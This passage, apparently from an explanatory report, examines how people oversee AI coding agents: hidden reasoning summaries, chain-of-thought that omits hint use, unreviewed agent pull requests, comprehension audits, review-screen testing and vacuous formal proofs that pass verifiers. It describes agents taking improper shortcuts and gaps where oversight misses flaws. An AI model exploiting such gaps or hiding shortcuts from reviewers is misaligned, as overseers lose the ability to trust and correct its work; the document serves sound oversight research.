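Claude Code also stopped showing the model's reasoning by default. In April 2026, Cherny explained that most people did not look at it, and that Claude Code responded faster when it did not have to summarize the reasoning. The change did not affect how the model reasoned, and users could turn the summaries back on.

Some users did read the reasoning. One often learned from it that the prompt was missing an instruction. Another read it when something failed, to find out what had gone wrong. A third set up a program to interrupt the agent whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared, because in that user's experience the word came before a poor shortcut.

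Reasoning is incomplete evidence, however. Reading it can expose a flaw but does little to show that the work is sound. Users in the same discussion cited Anthropic research in which models used hints to answer questions. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mentioned the hint in their reasoning 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut in 5% of runs, mentions it in its reasoning in a quarter of those, and never mentions one it did not take. Any mention then proves that the agent took a shortcut, but the absence of a mention only lowers the chance from 5% to 3.8%.

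The new default also left the reasoning out of the transcripts saved on users' computers. One user had analysed such transcripts and concluded that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that the missing text had probably distorted the analysis, but also listed two recent changes to how much the model reasoned. Hiding the reasoning made it harder for outsiders to check whether the product had changed.

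The wider complaints about quality turned out to be justified. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that three faults in the software around the model had caused real problems. One fault kept deleting Claude's older reasoning from a session, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. Futurism reported that developers at workshops in London in May were still raising concerns about the missing reasoning and, more broadly, the autonomy of agents. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, answered that the system was secure and that Anthropic had communicated too little.

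### Who reviews agent-written code

Developers who ignore the log can still check the finished code. On GitHub, a code-sharing website, they usually do this through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can comment on before someone merges them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in the remaining 16%.

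A comparison within the same projects weakens the evidence from those figures that people neglect agents' work. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people took part | 5.7% | 16.5% |
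| People's review comments, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| People's instructions to AI agents, per pull request | 0.17 | 0.01 |

People took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code, so the low figure of 16% seems to reflect, at least in part, which projects use agents. But people wrote fewer review comments on the agents' code, and they more often gave an agent instructions, such as to fix a failed test. The review comments include brief remarks such as "thanks" or "looks good to me", because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate these from technical criticism.

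The study also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and it counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had read and approved it. The 61% is therefore an upper estimate of how much agent-written code went unread at this stage.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) followed the projects of 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months to June 2026. It counted only merged pull requests. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of all pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is higher, since many tools leave no trace.

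Excluding accounts that merge hundreds of changes a quarter, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. For AI-assisted ones, the monthly rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap depends on how the projects are combined:

| June 2026 | No AI detected | AI detected |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate, every pull request counted equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Review rate, projects weighted by core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

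When every pull request counts equally, AI-assisted changes are less likely than other changes to have had a human reviewer, but projects that produce many pull requests dominate this average. The gap vanishes when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors, so it must come largely from projects with many AI-assisted changes and few regular contributors. A typical contributor works on a project where both kinds of change are equally likely to have a human reviewer.

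These review rates are much higher than those of Duma and colleagues, mainly because Bodkin and colleagues count a formal approval without comments as a review. A person commented on a specific line in only 20% to 26% of the pull requests, so at least two thirds of the reviewed changes had no such comment.

Bodkin and colleagues also report that comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, which they see as a sign of reduced attention. Their monthly counts can be used to separate two causes. The figures below cover merged changes reviewed by a person, and the last two rows are calculated from the published data.

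| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request than in early 2024, and the pull requests were much longer. For changes with no AI detected, the greater length accounts for about two thirds of the fall in comments per line. AI-assisted changes were longer still but received as many comments each as the others. If reviewers spend a fixed time on each change, as these numbers might suggest, they read a smaller share of a longer one. However, the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may sensibly skip.

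### Why comments do not measure sensitivity

Duma and colleagues state that they did not assess how effective the reviews were, and activity counts could not have shown this. If a share b of changes is flawed, and reviewers comment whenever they suspect a flaw, the share of changes with a comment is

b × H + (1 − b) × F

where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Suppose two teams each comment on 25% of changes, and 20% of the changes are flawed. One team might have an H of 85% and an F of 10%, which gives a d' of 2.3. The other might comment on a quarter of all changes at random, with a d' of 0. Their comment counts would be identical.

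A fall in comments is just as ambiguous. If the share of flawed changes dropped from 20% to 10%, the skilled team would comment on 17.5% of changes instead of 25%, even though its members were as able and careful as before. The same drop could also occur if reviewers raised their criterion for commenting or stopped reading the changes. Telling these causes apart would require knowing which changes were flawed.

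Reviewers can't catch flaws in changes they don't open, so the review rate limits how many they can catch. Accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, mostly with automation, had a human review rate of 20% in June 2026. If flaws were spread evenly across those pull requests, reviewers could have caught at most a fifth of them before merging. There is also some evidence that participation matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after a release. That study predates coding agents, and well-run projects may have both more reviewers and better code, which could explain the link.

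### Descriptions written by the agent

The agent may have written the description that usually opens a pull request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-written pull requests for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). They distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one, which gives reviewers enough context, evidence and access to a responsible person to use their time well. Correct code can be hard to review, and a description can be polished even when nobody has checked how the code behaves in unusual cases.

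Rahman and colleagues also review research on how agents describe their changes. Watanabe and colleagues found that features of these descriptions were associated with how much people engaged with a change and whether they merged it. Duma and colleagues cite work by Gong and colleagues, who found that people merged changes less often and more slowly when the description did not match the code. That could mean reviewers notice mismatches, or that agents describe their work badly when the work is bad.

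None of these studies tested in a controlled experiment whether an AI-written description changes how many bugs reviewers find. It could raise or lower that number. A description that names a case the agent left untested would direct reviewers to a likely flaw, as the pointers in an earlier section did. But reviewers could become more trusting if the description says only that all tests pass.

### Asking developers to explain the work

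Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test directly whether people understand the code they are responsible for. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Bodkin and colleagues are concerned about frontier AI companies, where AI now writes most new code and may help build its own successors. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

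The auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system, study its code and history, and call a meeting at short notice. The developers could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one developer would have to answer adequately on every important aspect. The standard would be highest for the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for decisions. Developers would also need to know the results well, but not to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

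If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of everything that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood that work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

The paper includes an invented example, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers, of a problem that an audit could find but review counts would not. A team has built a program that runs many experiments and automatically passes along the best model. People reviewed every pull request. The team leader tells the auditors that the program excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in the missing scores for those runs with the median of the completed runs, so the program could select a model from an unfinished run. The team fails the audit because nobody on it knows whether this has happened.

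In another invented case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. The engineer's argument for ignoring the first run is wrong, but the team passes the audit because the engineer understands what happened and can discuss the mistake. So the audit does not measure d' either. Someone can understand a system and still miss its flaws, or can find a flaw without knowing the code by using a good check, such as the plot of the flies' legs in the previous section.

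The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share f of projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 90% chance takes 22 audits if f is 10% and 45 if f is 5%.

This calculation assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they noticed only half of the teams that lacked understanding, a true rate of 10% would look like 5%, and the company would need 45 audits instead of 22. If they also wrongly failed 5% of competent teams, a company where every team understood its work would still have at least one failure in 22 audits about two thirds of the time.

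No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would succeed on this measure if they agreed at least 90% of the time. This test is weak if gaps in understanding are rare, because two auditors who each reported a gap in a random 5% of cases would also agree about 90% of the time.

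Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. External auditors might also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. The audits could still help by changing how people work. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more.

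## How to design and test a review screen

Designers can measure a review screen's error rates, so a test could have shown which of Claude Code's displays helped developers catch more faulty edits. Radiologists have run such tests for decades to decide how far they can compress a scan.

### Radiology's limits on compressed scans

Hospitals compress scans to save storage and network capacity, but irreversible compression discards detail. Radiologists therefore test compression with reader studies, in which doctors diagnose both compressed and uncompressed images. Many compare the results using ROC curves, which plot hit rate against false alarm rate. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

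In 2008, the Canadian Association of Radiologists published limits on irreversible image compression. They allow ratios of 20:1 to 30:1 for chest X-rays and 10:1 to 15:1 for chest CT scans, according to a table in *Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios for Medical Images Thin Slice CT* (Koff, Bak and colleagues, 2012). *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* describes the research behind the limits as a large study with 100 readers. That research did not cover thin CT slices, which contain more random noise than thicker slices and tolerate compression less well.

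Koff and colleagues filled that gap with 25 radiologists, who looked for subtle abnormalities in slices up to 3 mm thick. Each radiologist read 70 scans: ten uncompressed, and ten for each combination of compression ratio (6:1, 9:1 or 12:1) and format (JPEG or JPEG 2000). About one scan in five was normal. The d' column is calculated from the published rates. Its values are rough because the radiologists also had to name and locate what they found.

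| Format | Abnormal scans diagnosed | Normal scans called abnormal | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 70% | 39% | 0.81 |
| JPEG, all ratios | 60% | 39% | 0.53 |
| JPEG 2000, all ratios | 62% | 33% | 0.76 |

Koff and colleagues found no significant effect of compression and concluded that both formats are suitable at these ratios. The data don't justify that much confidence. Each radiologist saw only about two normal scans without compression, so the d' of 0.81 has a standard error of at least 0.2, and the apparent loss with JPEG could be real or due to chance. Each scan also seems to have appeared at only one ratio, so the scans at some ratios may have been harder. With JPEG, radiologists diagnosed 60% of the abnormal scans at 6:1, 52% at 9:1 and 68% at 12:1. Compression can't explain this order, because radiologists did best at the heaviest compression.

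A designer who wants to replace a long view with a short one faces the same problem. It is safer to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, and then test enough items to rule out a larger one.

The study also suggests that reviewers' opinions of a view are a poor substitute for testing it. The radiologists could see that JPEG images were worse than the originals, but their ratings of the damage barely correlated with their accuracy. Their average confidence was between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 in all three rows of the table.

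According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires a displayed scan to carry a label showing whether it has undergone irreversible compression and the approximate ratio. It bans such compression for the final reading of digital mammograms. A similar labelling rule would suit AI summaries. For example, a half-page summary could carry a label showing that the agent under review wrote it and that it condenses a 60,000-word log.

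### A protocol for testing a view

The experiments in the earlier sections suggest a test with six steps:

1. Collect real tasks of the kind reviewers will handle, with outputs that experts have checked against the full record.
2. Make flawed versions of half of them, using errors that AI systems have actually made. Include omissions, such as a skipped file or a search the agent never ran.
3. Plant each flaw in the record, and let the software that will run in everyday use produce the view from it.
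4. Assign items to views at random. Every item should appear in every view, but no reviewer should see the same item twice.
5. Ask reviewers for the probability that the item is flawed, from 0% to 100%, and for the flaw they suspect.
6. Report hit rate, false alarm rate, d', c and calibration, separately for each type of flaw where possible.

An experimenter can easily get the third step wrong by writing a mistake into a finished summary, which tests only whether people notice mistakes in summaries. In a proper test of the invoice example, the agent has to skip the foreign invoices, and the summariser then either mentions that they were skipped or doesn't. The experimenter can count how many flaws appear in the view, which is the quantity q from the section on summaries, and so separate the limits of the display from those of the reader.

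Sound items have no flaws to sort by type, so all flaw types share one false alarm rate. Suppose reviewers flag 16% of sound items, 84% of items with a wrong figure and 30% of items with an omission. Their d' is 2.0 for wrong figures and 0.5 for omissions. With equal numbers of both, the overall hit rate is 57% and the overall d' is 1.2, which is too low for wrong figures and too high for omissions.

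Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. If reviewers give each item in a group a 10% chance of being flawed, about 10% of the group should be flawed. The results depend on the test's base rate, which is the share of all its items that are flawed, so the figures need converting before anyone applies them to real work. Suppose half of all items in a test are flawed, and 20% of the items that reviewers rated at 10% turn out to be flawed. The odds that an item with that rating is flawed are then 1 to 4. If the base rate in real work is 5%, those odds fall to 1 to 76, or a chance of about 1.3%.

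### How many items the test needs

A measured d' is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of verdicts. If a test has n₁ flawed and n₂ sound items, the standard error is approximately

SE(d') = √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ φ(z(F))²) ]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. H(1 − H)/n₁ is the usual variance of a proportion, and dividing by φ² converts it to the scale of d'. With H at 0.84, F at 0.16 and 50 items of each kind, each term is about 0.045, so the standard error is √0.09, or 0.30. The reviewers' d' is 2.0, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6.

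Comparing two views takes many more items, because both measurements are uncertain. The table is for neutral reviewers, with an assumed d' of 2.0 for one view and 1.5 for the other. The last column gives the chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

| Flawed items per view (and as many sound) | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
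| 50 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 41% |
| 200 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 265 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 350 | 0.16 | 90% |

About 200 flawed and 200 sound items per view is therefore a reasonable minimum for telling apart two views that differ by 0.5, which makes 800 reviews in all. These would take about 50 hours at just under four minutes each, the average time in the last study of web-agent traces. Reliable figures for each type of flaw would take longer, because 200 flawed items split evenly among five types give only 40 of each.

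These numbers assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same person usually are not. Twenty verdicts from one careless reviewer contain less information about the view than twenty verdicts from different people. If verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, and each person judges 20 flawed items, the variance of the hit rate grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or almost two, so the test needs nearly twice as many items. Having each reviewer use both views, on different items and in random order, reduces this problem because a careless person then lowers the results for both.

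Adding reviewers does not make up for having too few different items, which was a weakness of the web-agent studies.

Experimenters should also calculate d' for each reviewer before averaging. Anna and Ben from the first section each have a d' of 1.28, but one is suspicious and the other trusting. Averaging their rates first would give a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, which correspond to a d' of only 1.05.

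### From the test to everyday use

Half the items in such a test are flawed, but in everyday use only one in twenty or one in a thousand may be. Because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier, reviewers will demand more evidence before they flag anything in everyday use. A reviewer with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 catches 84% of flaws in the test, but would catch 69% if c rose to 0.5 and 31% if it rose to 1.5. The test's d' therefore predicts everyday performance better than its hit rate does.

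Even reviewers' sensitivity to errors (d') may fall if boredom makes them read less carefully. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker, in *Another potential AI problem*, that people who check a system every day and never find anything wrong will stop paying attention. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals cited in the article, 34%, the largest share, named automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as the greatest human risk to their AI safety measures.

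Testing at the real base rate would take much longer. At 5%, a test would need 4,000 items per view to include 200 flawed ones, and reviewing them would take about 250 hours instead of 25. It is faster to measure d' in a balanced test, then plant a few flaws in live work to find out where reviewers set the criterion.

### Links, random samples and routing

Often the easiest way to improve a short view is to link each claim to its source, though the evidence for links is mixed. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, quotations from sources raised accuracy by four points, but in the last study of web-agent traces, a checklist linked to screenshots did not help reviewers catch more errors. Links also take time to check, and unopened links can make a view look better supported than it is. They do little to help reviewers notice omissions unless the screen also lists what is missing,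 such as files in the folder that the agent never opened.

Full review of a random sample covers omissions, because the reviewer works from the record, but it hardly reduces the number of flawed outputs that get through. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a sample of 50 contains two or three of them on average, and reading all 50 logs takes about 200 hours if each is as long as the invoice job's. The sample gives the organisation an estimate of how many flaws its ordinary reviewers miss. That estimate is imprecise, because even if auditors find no flaws in 50 approved outputs, almost 6% of all approved outputs could still be flawed.

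Routing sends the outputs most likely to be flawed, or most harmful if they are, to the most thorough review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach for agents. It says people cannot approve every action in a long chain and should instead decide at set points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

Reviewers seem to prefer targeted checks to checking everything. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using the AI's known weaknesses to find undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops looked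 at what people wanted from a screen and did not measure how many wrong grades they caught.

Suppose a program flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, it sends 230 to reviewers, who see the full record and catch 84% of the flawed outputs they review. They would catch 34, compared with 42 if they reviewed all 1,000, with less than a quarter of the work. Flawed outputs would also make up 17% of their queue instead of 5%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. However, ten flawed outputs would go through without any human review. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to learn what kinds of flaw the program misses.

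### A second reviewer needs a different view

AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that double reading, in which a second person also reads each image, improves detection in mammography and chest radiography, but that hospitals find it slow and costly. Researchers tested whether software could replace the second person on 300 chest X-rays, 111 of which showed a confirmed nodule. The software did not do better than a human.

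Two reviewers of AI work may both read the same incomplete summary, whereas two radiologists both see the full image. The table shows a hypothetical case in which any one summary omits half the flaws. Each reviewer flags 84% of summaries in which a flaw is visible and 16% of the rest, and the organisation investigates if either reviewer flags the output.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
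|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Two reviewers, same summary | 63% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Two reviewers, separately written summaries | 75% | 29% | 1.2 |
| Two reviewers, each flaw visible in exactly one view | 87% | 29% | 1.6 |

If a second reviewer sees the same summary as the first, they catch more flaws only by raising more alarms, and d' does not improve. It is better to show the second reviewer something the first did not see. For example, if the first read the agent's account, the second could read the list of source files. The last row is the ideal case, but separate summaries by similar AI models would probably omit many of the same things.

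The two reviewers also have to reach their verdicts separately. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later analysis. The same rule would stop the second reviewer from following the first. Adding a second reviewer doubles the number of reviews the organisation pays for and, in this example, almost doubles the number of false alarms.

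### Planted flaws in live work

An organisation can also plant known flaws, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in the live queue. They suggest that reviewers who miss canaries should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. American Banker reports that the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team and asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the work.

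Planting flawed outputs in the queue is a way to measure a reviewer's hit rate, but it also raises the base rate of flaws. If a queue of 1,000 outputs has 50 real flaws, adding 50 planted ones raises the share of flawed outputs from 5% to 9.5%. For a reviewer with a d' of 2 who wants to be right as often as possible, the best criterion c then falls from 1.5 to 1.1. They would catch about 22 of the 50 real flaws instead of 16, and wrongly flag 16 sound outputs instead of 6. Real reviewers may shift their criterion less than this, as the viewers of rare fakes did.

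Someone has to invent the flaws, and the software must remove every one before the work goes out. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted flaws, which would make their hit rate on them weak evidence of how well they catch real ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted flaws can flag almost everything, so an organisation that uses them should count false alarms too.

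### What a better screen leaves unsolved

Mitchell and colleagues' main, broader objection is that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skill, attention and grasp of the situation that supervision requires. Reviewers need these same abilities to use links, explanations and logs. No screen can fix approval fatigue after hours of work, or a reviewer's lack of understanding of the task. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important decisions, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from doing the review.

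Their position paper draws on research into automation and includes no trial of the full set of measures. But an organisation could test its central claim by using the protocol above on the same reviewers when they start and again after several months, with new items of equal difficulty. A fall in d' would support the claim. If only c rose, canaries or a reminder might be enough to correct it. A single test with new volunteers could not detect either change.

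The best long-term evidence about oversight work so far comes from a small field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). For three months, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from students and colleagues, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

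In the final weeks, the researchers changed the screen in six ways. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and they had some reason to, because the team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in the oversight arrangement and that interface design could not repair it. The study had eight people and no planted errors, so it cannot show whether more satisfied tutors caught more mistakes.

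### When a machine reads the proof

In formal verification, a reviewer can approve work after reading almost none of it. Someone states a property of a program in precise mathematical language, an AI writes a proof that the program has the property, and a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is itself a small, verified program. The PCP theorem allows reliable spot checks of specially encoded proofs, but a computer can read an ordinary formal proof in full.

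A proof checker can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to check. In 2026, Claude wrote a version for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). A mathematician who trusts the checker needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

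Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied the method to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal properties, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library many varied inputs and watches for crashes. It can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input up to 64 MB.

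OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, which would take a person 25 working years to read at one line per second. A review screen can instead show one sentence stating that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

That sentence preserves almost all the information about whether the program can crash, but contains little about whether the library works well. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could still be proved never to crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees apply to 239 specific entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Someone who uses the library differently, or on another kind of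 chip, has to decide whether the proof still applies. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is choosing the property to prove, the model and the assumptions. Their firm sells help with these choices, but the experimental evidence supports their argument.

In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 used a method from earlier research to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no property that the result had to satisfy, and only 1.9% referred to a separately defined requirement. The other 3.4% may include sound requirements written in a different form. For the 94.7%, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program would finish, but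 not that its answer would be right. A screen that displayed only "verified" would have misled the reviewer about almost every accepted program.

A stated property can also be too weak. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that always returns 0 satisfies the property "the result is at least 0", although 0 is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7. With the researchers' own system, every proof referred to a defined requirement, but 11% of the verified programs in one set of problems and 15% in another failed hidden tests.

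Vempaty and colleagues recommend checking the property itself, for example by running it on answers already known to be right or wrong. A property that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 fails this check. The wrong answers serve as planted flaws that test the specification. Designers could also plant properties that are too weak, to test the people who approve specifications.

Most office work has no complete formal specification, but parts of it can be formally specified. In the invoice example, a short program could check that every invoice in the folder appears either in the spreadsheet or on a list of exceptions. The half-page summary would then show the result and the list, so the manager would learn about the foreign invoices without opening the log. The check would not reveal a wrong exchange rate, so the manager would still have to ask what else could make the average wrong.
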